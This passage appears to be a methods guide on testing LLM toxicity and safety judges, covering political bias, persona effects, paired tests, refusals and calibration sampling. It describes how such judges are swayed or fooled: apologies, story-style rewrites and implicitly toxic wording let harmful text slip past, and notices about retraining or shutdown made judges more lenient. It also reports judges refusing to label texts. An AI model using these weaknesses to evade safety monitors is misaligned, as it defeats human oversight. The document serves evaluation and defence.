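| Model | Aggression total | Awareness of demeaning content | Accuracy on ParaDetox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B | 66 | not given as a number | 70.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 67 | 91.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69 | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4 | 77 | 94.4% | 90.8% |
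| GPT-4 Turbo | 77 | 97.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 108 | 92.8% | 61.2% |

The apparent support for the claim depends on a single model. The correlation between aggression and accuracy is −0.55 across all seven models but +0.27 without GPT-3.5, and seven models are too few to establish much either way. Llama 2 70B is a difficult case for LATTE because it was the least aggressive of the seven and passed both tests for demeaning content, yet it flagged 56% of the harmless ParaDetox texts. An operator relying only on the qualification tests would have deployed a judge that was wrong about most of these harmless texts.

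It is also doubtful that the questionnaire measures a model's disposition. Psychologists designed it for people, who have tempers and can get into fights. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would score high without being hostile, which may be why the smallest Llama 2 scored 135. Koh and colleagues also told the model to answer as a person with beliefs, and later to judge as a scoring machine. A leaning that appears under the first instruction may not appear under the second.

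Political questionnaires have similar weaknesses. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle et al., 2025) cites work by Röttger and others which found that models' political leanings are highly unstable and can shift with small changes in phrasing or context.

### GPT-4 and the contentious Korean questions

Koh and colleagues tested GPT-4 on partiality using SQuARe, a dataset of sensitive questions and answers based on Korean culture. They had it judge one-sided answers to contentious questions. Their definition of partiality counts such answers as toxic. GPT-4 scored 18.0%, far below the 50% they give as chance. They attribute the low score to GPT-4's failure on the political compass test.

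GPT-4 may have scored so far below chance because it rarely judged ordinary political opinions to be toxic, which is a simpler explanation than that it had the right answers backwards. One of the published examples argues that South Korea should have its own nuclear weapons, and another that a higher property tax is needed to stabilise house prices. If every text in the test was a one-sided answer like these, as the examples suggest, then 18.0% is just a true positive rate, and a judge that never called an opinion toxic would score 0%. The prompt did say that committing to a stance might be toxic because it could suppress minority opinions or reinforce biases, but a judge could reasonably accept this definition and still find that a view on property tax does neither.

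Other details further weaken the political explanation. Llama 2 70B was placed on the libertarian left too, but it scored 43.8%. If political bias were the cause, a left-leaning judge should pass left-wing answers and flag right-wing ones, but Koh and colleagues don't report results by political direction. The prompt also limited the reply to five words and left out the instruction to think step by step, which alone could have lowered the score. A judge trained mostly on English text may fail to identify opinions that are sensitive in South Korea.

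Koh and colleagues also describe a case in which a model seemed to contradict itself. When asked whether companies should develop ordering machines that elderly people can easily use, the model said yes without giving the other side. But it rated as non-toxic an answer from the dataset that called such machines unnecessary for now. They consider this paradoxical because the model had given a one-sided answer and then approved another. However, the answer it approved was the opposite of its own, and a biased judge would have flagged a view it disagreed with. The case therefore suggests tolerance of opinions more than partisanship. It also isn't an example of a judge favouring its own output.

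Koh and colleagues were probably right not to use their judges on contentious questions, because the judges' verdicts didn't match the labels. But they haven't shown that political leanings caused the mismatch.

### What happens when researchers change the leaning

LATTE compares different models, which vary in much more than their political leanings, so experiments that change the leaning of a single model are more informative. One such study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), inspired LATTE's neutrality tests. According to Civelli and colleagues, it found that models pick up political leanings from their training text, and that these leanings lead to unequal treatment of identity groups in later tasks. Feng and colleagues could also shift a single model's leaning by training it further.

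Civelli and colleagues changed only the prompt, having six open models take the political compass test under 200,000 invented personas. They picked 400 personas per model from the extremes of the results, and the models then judged hate speech under each of these. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-32B judged 80.8% of 10,000 texts correctly without a persona and an average of 81.3% with one.

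The mix of errors did change. With personas from the authoritarian right, Llama 3.1 70B had a TPR of 74%, and its published precision and flag rate imply an FPR of about 20%. With personas from the libertarian left, the TPR was 84% and the FPR about 24%. Accuracy was nearly the same because the extra false alarms offset the extra hate speech caught. An operator who checked only accuracy would have overlooked a ten-point difference in the share of hate speech the model failed to flag.

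The effect was larger for abuse of political groups. The table shows the share of hateful texts that two of the models detected when given left-wing and right-wing personas.

| Target of the abuse | Llama 3.1 8B, left | Llama 3.1 8B, right | Llama 3.1 70B, left | Llama 3.1 70B, right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
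| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

The smaller model caught more abuse with left-wing personas, whoever the target was, which is what a lower threshold would produce. The larger model and Qwen2.5-32B both caught more abuse when it targeted their persona's own side. A change of threshold can't explain that, because it would move all the rates in the same direction. These results are weak evidence that more capable models are more partisan, since they cover only three text models from two families.

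Effects on ordinary hate speech can be much smaller. In *SubData* (2024), a study by some of the same researchers, left-wing personas again led three models to flag more content, but for two of them the odds of a flag rose by only about 7%, which would move a flag rate of 50% to just under 52%. Non-political personas can also shift hate speech labels, as *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found when it gave four open models the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types.

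A political leaning can even improve a judge's accuracy. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), all the models judged texts too harshly, calling normal texts offensive or offensive texts hate speech. Two of them, Mistral and GPT-OSS, agreed with the human labels substantially better with a right-wing persona than with a left-wing one. The right-wing persona probably made them less likely to flag texts, which offset their tendency to flag too much. The persona still isn't neutral, and it would probably make a model that flagged too little less accurate.

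These experiments show that telling a model to take a side can change its toxicity verdicts, sometimes by a lot. They don't show that a model's default leaning has the same effect, since toxicity judges aren't normally told to be extreme partisans. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) offers some reassurance. It compared models' labels with those of individual annotators on four datasets and found no substantial disagreement along demographic lines. The choice of model, the prompt and the amount of disagreement among annotators predicted whether a model agreed with a person far better than demographics did. This doesn't rule out a partisan bias, because the comparison was by demographic group rather than political view.

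An operator should leave personas out of a judge's prompt unless there is a good reason to include one, and should repeat the tests if a persona changes.

### A better test of neutrality

To find out whether a political leaning harms a model's toxicity judgements, an experimenter should change only the leaning and keep the model, the judging prompt, the definition of toxicity and the texts the same. Giving the model a partisan persona comes close to this, but the model may only be role-playing a partisan moderator. To avoid this problem, the experimenter could instead train one copy of the model on left-wing text and another on the same amount of right-wing text, then check that both are still equally good at an unrelated task.

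The test should also use pairs of texts that are identical except for the target, because other differences between texts can hide a bias. With left-wing personas, Llama 3.1 70B caught similar shares of the abuse of left-wingers (61.2%) and right-wingers (63.1%), but these were different texts. If the abuse of right-wingers was cruder, a neutral judge would have caught clearly more of it, and the similar rates would be a sign of bias. The collection should also include harmless pairs, because false alarms could not be measured with Civelli and colleagues' political texts, which were all hateful.

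Operators can use such pairs to test a judge without a questionnaire. Suppose an evaluator judges 200 invented pairs of toxic texts, in which one version attacks group A and the other attacks group B.

| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs |
|---|---:|
| Flags both versions | 155 |
| Flags only the attack on A | 25 |
| Flags only the attack on B | 5 |
| Flags neither | 15 |

The evaluator's overall TPR is again 85%, but it catches 90% of the attacks on A and only 80% of the attacks on B. Its verdicts differ in 30 pairs, and in 25 of those it catches only the attack on A. If it treated the groups alike, each of the 30 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about three times in 10,000, so the evaluator clearly treats the groups differently.

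Whether unequal verdicts are a fault depends on the definition of toxicity. Some people think an insult to a persecuted minority is worse than the same insult to a majority, and a specification based on that view should lead to unequal verdicts. The operator has to decide whether to adopt that view before running the test. Testing more than a few groups is also useful. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared moderation systems across 125 groups and found that the systems set systematically different thresholds, so a system that is even-handed about two groups may not be about a third.

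### Does safety training help or hurt?

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that chat models trained to avoid harmful output, as most are, judged hate speech more accurately than "uncensored" models, which have had little of this training. Under strict scoring, the safety-trained models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. Political personas also swayed the safety-trained models less. These results contradict the view, held by some people, that safety training makes models prudish judges and that uncensored models would be more objective. The study compared models as people deploy them, so other differences between the models may account for some of the gap. Still, there's little reason to prefer an uncensored judge on grounds of accuracy.

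An older study, *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024), concludes instead that alignment training made models worse at detecting obvious racial slurs. Both findings can be true, since a model can improve overall and still get worse on one kind of text.

Safety training may also make a model flag too much. Koh and colleagues suggest that safety training explains Llama 2 70B's low aggression score, and it could equally explain the model's many false alarms on ParaDetox. If so, the same training helped the model pass the neutrality test and made it a worse judge. Operators should therefore check both whether the judge tolerates abuse and how often it flags harmless texts that mention sensitive subjects.

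### When a judge refuses to answer

Safety training can also lead a judge to refuse to label a text. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024), some test sentences triggered the models' guardrails, and the researchers counted these refusals as verdicts of "hate" because the refusal messages mentioned hateful or offensive language. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) counted outputs that its software couldn't read as "not offensive". This rule distorted the results little, since there were only 25 such outputs and most had harmless causes such as Polish input. It would distort them much more in a study with many refusals.

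A third option is to drop refusals from the analysis, as *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) did for posts that models refused to edit. But models don't refuse at random. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the toxicity, and the texts they refused were generally more toxic than average. A model may be more willing to label a text than to rewrite it, but if refusals to label follow the same pattern, dropping them removes some of the most toxic texts from the count.

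The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the example evaluator refuses to label 200 of the 1,000 toxic texts and 100 of the 9,000 others in the usual set of 10,000. On the rest, it has its normal TPR of 85% and FPR of 8%.

| Treatment of refusals | TPR | FPR | Share of texts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count as toxic | 88% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Count as not toxic | 68% | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Drop | 85% | 8.0% | 14.4% |

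Dropping the refused texts seems to leave the evaluator's error rates intact, but it lowers the share of toxic texts in the collection from 10% to 8.2%. Counting refusals as toxic works fairly well in this example because two thirds of the refused texts are toxic, but it would work badly for an evaluator that refused whenever a text mentioned religion. The safest approach is to record refusals as a separate outcome, report how many there were, and have people label those texts.

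## Testing whether the text being judged sways the verdict

A model can recognise toxicity and treat different groups alike, yet still react to features of a text unrelated to its toxicity, such as a polite opening or the word "you". This happens because evaluators learn from data in which some features often occur with toxicity and others rarely do. An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) point out in *Safer or Luckier?* that if most of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree well with the human labels. A better test is to change the feature without changing the toxicity and see whether the verdict changes.

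### Words that often appear in abuse

Toxicity classifiers are known to be swayed by individual words. An early version of Perspective API gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" was much more common in the toxic comments in its training data than in the non-toxic ones. The same weakness can lead a classifier to flag a news report that quotes a slur, a reply that repeats an insult in order to reject it (counterspeech), or programming advice about how to kill a process. Results for classifiers don't apply to LLM judges, which may make better use of the rest of the sentence but have their own weaknesses.

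One of these is a tendency to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that Claude Haiku 5.5 calls "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". They compared several evaluators with crowd ratings of 1.25 million comments from news sites. The table shows how often each evaluator flagged comments that most raters had called non-toxic.

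| Evaluator | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify (classifier) | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

The Claude models flagged three to four times as many comments as the raters did, which accounts for part of the difference from Detoxify. But when Haiku gave scores from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as the raters, it flagged harmless comments with four or more such words about five times as often as those with none.

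Comments that say "you" may also be more hostile in other ways, so Yue and Vance edited comments to test the word separately. Changing "they" to "you" in clearly harmless replies deep in a thread raised Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6% and Sonnet's from 13.8% to 20.1%. The same kind of edit changed the classifiers' rates by between −0.6 and +2.7 points. The word itself therefore causes some of the false flags. Rewriting comments with four or more second-person words lowered Haiku's false positive rate by 12 points, less than a third of the gap in the table, so the rest must come from things that go along with addressing someone, such as disagreement.

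This bias can produce a false research finding. People say "you" more often deeper in a reply thread. In the human ratings, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. In Haiku's ratings, it rose by 0.93 points, so a researcher who relied on Haiku would have concluded that arguments get more toxic as they go on.

### Apologies, citations and style

Polite wording can have the opposite effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 as judges on 2,303 pairs of replies about five subjects, including toxicity, self-harm and misinformation. The judge had to pick the safer reply or declare a tie. In one test, it compared each reply with a copy that began with an apology for not being able to answer and then answered anyway. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic copy (the share of choices for the copy minus the share for the original)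 was up to 98%. The figure was 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Cohere's Command R Plus nearly always declared a tie, and the smaller Command R had a net preference of 49% for the original.

Because the two versions were nearly identical, even a very slight preference could decide every comparison, so the 98% doesn't mean that an apology hides 98% of toxic text. In a more realistic second test, the judges compared replies from two different models, and the researchers added an apology to every reply from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by only one point with Command R Plus and Mistral Large. Swapping the order of the two replies had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. Neither test measures how much an apology changes the verdict when a judge rates one text at a time.

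No judge clearly preferred replies made to sound scholarly with fake citations, and several rated them lower, although the researchers had expected the citations to make the replies more convincing. Extra length and a friendly offer of further help barely affected win rates.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how style affects judges that rate one reply at a time. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news item and a story. People labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels 99% to 100% of the time. The table compares four guard models' results on the original replies and on the stories.

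| Judge | Harmful replies missed: original | Harmful replies missed: story | Harmless replies flagged: original | Harmless replies flagged: story |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The story style made three of the four judges more lenient towards both harmful and harmless replies, much as a higher threshold would. It made Llama Guard 3 slightly stricter. Each percentage is based on only 50 replies, so WildGuard's ten-point change comes from five replies. The bulleted lists changed the share of missed replies by no more than two points. These labels cover more than toxicity, so the effects may be larger or smaller for toxicity alone.

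Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write toxic replies without abusive words. Perspective API missed 97% of the replies that people judged toxic, and an LLM judge of the time missed 58%. This isn't a paired comparison, so it doesn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the message. A judge that copes well with ordinary changes of wording may still fail on text written to fool it.

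### When the prompt mentions consequences

A judge's instructions can also sway its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept 1,520 responses fixed and changed only a short notice in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The responses included good answers, subtly harmful ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. Three open models judged each response as safe or unsafe under four conditions, producing 18,240 verdicts. One condition had no notice. In the other three, the judges were told that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

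In the result they highlight, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful responses unsafe without a notice and 23.3% with the notice about release, a drop of 9.8 points. They report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and notice on HarmBench and WildGuard, the two safety datasets that supplied most of the responses. However, the detailed results in their appendix give average drops of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Judges were more lenient with a notice in 46 of the 72 comparisons on these datasets, stricter in 16 and unchanged in 10. The notices probably made the judges more lenient, but on average by less than the headline figures suggest.

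It's also unclear whether the stated consequences caused the change. The neutral prompt had no notice, while the other three told the judge that it was taking part in an important evaluation. A judge that weighed consequences should have become stricter after reading the notice about release, but that notice mostly made the judges more lenient, so any official-sounding notice might have had this effect. A notice of the same length that mentions no consequences would have been a better control. Gupta and colleagues also report no repeat runs, and the judge with the 9.8-point drop used random sampling, so some of its verdicts would have changed anyway.

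The researchers searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's written reasoning for references to the consequences for the model being judged. They found none in 4,560 verdicts and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning wouldn't reveal the bias. But the search may not have worked, because its terms included "consequence" and "production", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful text. In any case, the judge doesn't need to know what will happen to the model, so the prompt can leave this out.

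### Toxic text earlier in the context

Toxic upstream text could make a judge more likely to call later text toxic, or less likely to because the later text looks mild by comparison.

Some influence from earlier text is legitimate, because context can change what a text means. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), the share of comments that people called toxic rose from 4.4% to 6.4% when they could see the preceding comment. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) found that most ratings stayed the same and most of those that changed went down. Welbl and colleagues sensibly told their human raters to rate only the machine-written continuation, but in light of the prompt. Under this rule, praise for a group's folk songs is non-toxic even after a hateful prompt, while the words "in nice houses" are toxic if they complete a claim that poor people don't deserve to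 live there.

The closest evidence about toxicity comes from Yue and Vance, who showed the judges each reply both alone and with the comment it answered. With the comment included, Haiku flagged 69% of the toxic replies to toxic comments and 73% of the toxic replies to civil ones. Without it, the figures were 68% and 65%. The judge may therefore be less likely to flag a toxic reply when it follows a toxic comment than when it follows a civil one. A small Qwen model showed a larger gap, flagging 17% of toxic replies after toxic comments and 27% after civil ones. GPT-2 showed the opposite pattern, writing more toxic text after toxic openings. Human raters who saw the earlier comment also found a stronger link between toxic comments and toxic replies than raters who didn't, while the models' verdicts showed a weaker link when the comment was included. Because a comment and its reply belong to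 the same conversation, these results don't show what happens with unrelated passages.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, tested judges on separate items, though the items were research proposals. Three judges each accepted or rejected 30 proposals in a single context, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this gap could arise even if the judge had no memory, because each proposal appears once per batch, so the proposals left after an acceptance are slightly weaker on average. But the effect remained for all three judges when Li and Ding fitted a model that adjusts for the quality of each proposal. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that a score left in the context from an earlier call also makes a judge's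 next score less independent.

These results make it plausible that a toxic passage would make a judge more lenient towards the next one, but none of the experiments measured how a toxic passage changes the rating of an unrelated passage that follows it. An operator could test this by having the judge rate the same passage alone, after a toxic passage, and after a harmless passage of the same length.

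### How to run a paired test

The same procedure works for any property of the text or its surroundings:

1. Choose one property to change, such as an apology, an identity word or quotation marks around an insult.
2. Make two versions of each text that differ only in that property. Include both toxic and harmless texts.
3. Have people rate each version without seeing the other one, and discard the pairs in which the toxicity changed.
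4. Run the judge on both versions in fresh contexts with the same settings, then run it again on the originals.
5. Count the flips in each direction and compare them with the flips between the two runs on the originals.

Good sources of properties to test include the exclusions in the written specification and the habits of the models whose output the judge will see. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. One language model rewrites wrong answers to make them more tempting, the judge explains the mistakes it then makes, and the first model turns those explanations into a list of possible biases. The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, but some may be noise because it counts a bias as real if the error rate rises at all.

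The human check matters because small edits can change the meaning. Haiku flagged the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater called toxic, but changing "you" to "they" reversed its verdict. Haiku may well have been right about both versions, because the original is plainly an insult and it's reasonable to think that insulting someone to their face is worse than insulting someone who isn't there.

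Tests need repeat runs because judges don't always give the same answer twice. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that up to 5.7% of a judge's votes changed on a second run, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) include repeat runs in their *Judge Reliability Harness*, free software from RAND that generates paired tests and lets people review them. In their trial on HarmBench, judges gave the expected verdict on 72% of paraphrased texts and 68% of exact duplicates, which gives no reason to blame the paraphrasing for their errors. The trial used just ten original texts, so neither figure is precise.

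In an invented example, a test set has 100 toxic and 100 harmless replies, each paired with a copy that starts with an apology, for 200 pairs in total. The evaluator has the usual error rates on the originals.

| Result | Toxic replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags on the originals | 85 | 8 |
| Flags on the versions with an apology | 71 | 5 |
| Flags lost after adding the apology | 17 | 4 |
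| Flags gained after adding the apology | 3 | 1 |
| Flags lost on a repeat run | 4 | 1 |
| Flags gained on a repeat run | 3 | 2 |

Adding the apology flips 25 verdicts, but rerunning the evaluator on unchanged text flips 10, so the number of flips alone overstates the effect. The direction of the flips is more informative. A repeat run is as likely to remove a flag as to add one, and here it removes five and adds five. With the apology, the evaluator removes 21 flags and adds 4. If the apology made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about nine times in 10,000.

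The apology lowers the TPR from 85% to 71% and the FPR from 8% to 5%. If one model began every reply with an apology and another never did, the evaluator would flag 11.6% of the first model's replies and 15.7% of the second's, even if exactly 10% of each model's replies were toxic. An effect this large shows up clearly in 200 pairs. Reliably detecting a two-point shift with similar noise would take over a thousand pairs.

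### Which remedies help

The easiest remedy is to supply a better definition, but a judge may not follow it. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, the false rise in toxicity along a thread grew from 1.24 to about 1.50 points per level. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised the error to 2.07. Adding eight labelled examples slightly improved Haiku's agreement with the raters but also made the false trend worse. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) similarly found that examples tended to raise older models' toxicity ratings even when this wasn't appropriate. The error fell by about two thirds when Haiku gave a score from 0 to 100 under Perspective API's definition and flagged only as many comments as the raters had. An operator should therefore repeat the paired test after every change to the prompt, since better agreement with human labels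 doesn't show that a bias has shrunk.

Rewriting the text neutrally before judging it removes some false flags, but it also removes evidence. When Yue and Vance changed every "you" to the third person, Haiku's FPR fell from 18.8% to 15.8% and its TPR from 65.0% to 60.7%. In a collection of 10,000 texts, 1,000 of them toxic, that would mean 270 fewer false flags and 43 more missed toxic texts. Whether this is a good trade depends on the purpose, and it's a poor one if the specification covers insults to the user. A language model doing the rewriting may also soften the abuse, refuse to rewrite the most toxic texts, or introduce a style that sways the judge, as the stories did.

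Scoring each passage in its own context is the most reliable protection against influence from unrelated passages, because the judge's input doesn't include them. The main drawback is having to resend the instructions each time. Shuffling the passages and averaging the scores is a weaker substitute. Li and Ding show that it can identify the best item in a batch but can give biased comparisons between two groups of items, no matter how many runs are averaged. When a text's meaning depends on what came before, as with a reply to a question, the prompt should include that earlier text, marked as context rather than text to score.

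Panels of several judges help when the judges have opposing biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant picked three judges partly because they had opposing preferences for the first or second reply. The majority vote was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges were, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected it. In one of Dev and colleagues' tests, the best panel of three was no more accurate than the best single judge. A panel can do little about a bias that its members share. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested were more likely to flag harmless comments that often used the word "you", so a majority vote among them would probably have the same bias.

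## Measuring the evaluator's error rates on the text it will actually see

To measure how often an evaluator is wrong about a pipeline's output, an operator needs a calibration set, which is a small sample of that output labelled by people. The operator then compares their labels with the evaluator's verdicts. Paired tests can show that an apology or the word "you" sways the evaluator, but they don't measure this error rate. Published error rates are a poor substitute because they depend on the texts as well as the evaluator. An evaluator that did well on forum comments may do badly on a chat model's long, polite replies. Researchers call this difference between test texts and real ones distribution shift.

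The comparison should give the true positive rate and the false positive rate separately, because evaluators with opposite faults can have the same accuracy. Dev and colleagues had judges check 32 records of AI agents at work, 16 of which broke a set of rules. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations and passed 15 of the clean records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 of the violations and passed 12 of the clean records. Both judges were therefore right on 26 records. The samples are too small to rank them.

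### Drawing and labelling the sample

A simple random sample works when toxic texts are common. But at a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 random texts contain only about ten toxic ones, too few to estimate a TPR. Sampling flagged and unflagged texts separately and then weighting the results is more efficient.

Suppose the example evaluator flags 1,570 of the usual 10,000 texts. The operator picks 300 flagged and 300 unflagged texts at random, and people label all 600.

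| | Labelled toxic | Labelled not toxic | Texts that each label stands for |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged sample | 162 | 138 | 5.2 |
| Unflagged sample | 5 | 295 | 28.1 |

The 162 toxic texts in the flagged sample represent about 848 correct flags, and the five in the unflagged sample represent about 141 misses. The estimated TPR is therefore 848 ÷ (848 + 141), or 86%, and the same method gives an FPR of 8%. Without the weights, the operator would get a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 32%, both too high, because half the sample comes from the small flagged group.

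Most of the uncertainty about the TPR comes from the five misses. With five toxic texts found among 300, the true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.9%, which puts the TPR between 72% and 95%. If the operator labelled 1,000 unflagged texts and found 18 toxic ones, the range would narrow to about 78% to 90%. Extra labels therefore usually narrow the range more on unflagged texts than on flagged ones, even though nearly all unflagged texts turn out to be harmless. If the evaluator gives scores, the operator can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and give those texts a smaller weight.

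The people who label the texts shouldn't see the evaluator's verdict, score or explanation. Someone who knows that a judge flagged a reply may keep looking for an insult until they find one. The operator should also shuffle the flagged and unflagged texts together, since a labeller who gets them in separate batches will soon guess which is which. The labellers need the same written specification and context as the evaluator. If the operator uses their labels to improve the prompt or choose a threshold, they should measure the final error rates on a fresh sample. The operator can then use those rates to correct a reported toxicity rate or, as in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), to certify a toxicity classifier using an imperfect judge.

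A single pair of rates can hide large differences between groups of texts. In this invented breakdown, the usual 10,000 texts are in two languages, and 10% of the texts in each language are toxic.

| | Language A | Language B | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic texts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Non-toxic texts | 7,200 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| TPR | 90% | 65% | 85% |
| FPR | 6% | 16% | 8% |
| Precision | 63% | 31% | 54% |
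| Share of texts flagged | 14.4% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

The evaluator misses 35% of the toxic texts in language B, yet its judgements make that language look more toxic than language A. The same can happen between toxicity factors or between the models that wrote the texts, so the operator should estimate its error rates for each group that matters.

Measuring error rates separately for each group takes many labels. With 100 labelled toxic texts from a group, a TPR of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points, and halving that margin takes 400. Three source models, two toxicity factors and four languages make 24 combinations. At 100 toxic texts each, they would require 2,400 toxic texts and many more harmless ones. Few operators can afford to label that many. A reasonable compromise is to concentrate on the groups where errors would do the most harm, and to pool other groups only if small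 samples suggest similar error rates.

### What flagged texts alone can't show

Estimating the evaluator's TPR requires labelling some unflagged texts, even though few of them are toxic. Labels on the flagged texts alone give the precision, which is 54% in the example. But the precision would be the same if the evaluator had missed 850 toxic texts instead of 150, while the TPR would be 50% instead of 85%. Labelling more flagged texts wouldn't distinguish these cases. The FPR would differ less, at 8.7% instead of 8%, because most unflagged texts are harmless in both cases.

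Labelling only flagged texts also makes it hard to assess a second evaluator, as an audit from March 2026 shows. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers from the Technical University of Munich and Mila, a Canadian research institute, collected replies to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, some plain and others altered to get past models' safety training. The replies came from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. People rated each reply from 1 (a refusal with an explanation) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. They then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

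The judges did little better than guessing. The researchers tested them on 2,746 replies, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and request type, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma.

A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. The researchers also calculated the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that guesses. For JailJudge on replies by Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the request was altered.

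The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The larger number is probably right, since it is the sum of the 2,370 replies the researchers labelled themselves and the 4,272 they hired people to label. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), although 1,437 is 22% of the total. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper says there are fewer replies at higher harmfulness ratings. A 78/22 split in either direction doesn't fit the paper's description of the data as "relatively balanced". The balanced subset avoids this problem because it has equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

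The main limit of the audit is that people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers did this because some of the methods produced thousands of failed attempts, and labelling them all would have used up the budget. But this removed nearly all the easy harmless replies, such as plain refusals. The harmless replies that remained were ones StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, and other judges may well get them wrong too. The audit also left out every harmful reply that StrongREJECT missed.

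A filter like this can make a decent evaluator look poor. Suppose a second evaluator also has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 8% on the usual 10,000 texts, but tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

| Texts | Toxic texts caught by the second evaluator | Harmless texts wrongly flagged by it | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the first | 800 of 850 | 500 of 720 | 62% |
| Not flagged by the first | 50 of 150 | 220 of 8,280 | 65% |
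| All | 850 of 1,000 | 720 of 9,000 | 88.5% |

Testing the second evaluator only on the first one's flags would make it look not much better than guessing. The audit's near-chance accuracy therefore applies to a pipeline in which one judge rechecks what another has flagged, not to the judges' accuracy on all output. It also shows that many of the flags in a study of this kind may be false.

Some of the errors may also come from differing definitions of harm. The labellers looked for intent to comply, so they counted instructions as harmful even if they would never work, and a judge using another definition could reasonably disagree. The four judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and harassment was only one of several categories, so newer judges of toxicity may do better. But an operator who expects attacks on the system should include them in the calibration set, because good results on ordinary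 conversations may not carry over.

### Agreement between judges is not correctness

Operators who can't afford human labels sometimes check whether several judges agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with a concordance score of 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that label a reply harmful and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the vote. With four judges, a unanimous vote scores 1, a three-to-one vote scores 0.19 and a tie scores 0. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but usually wrong.

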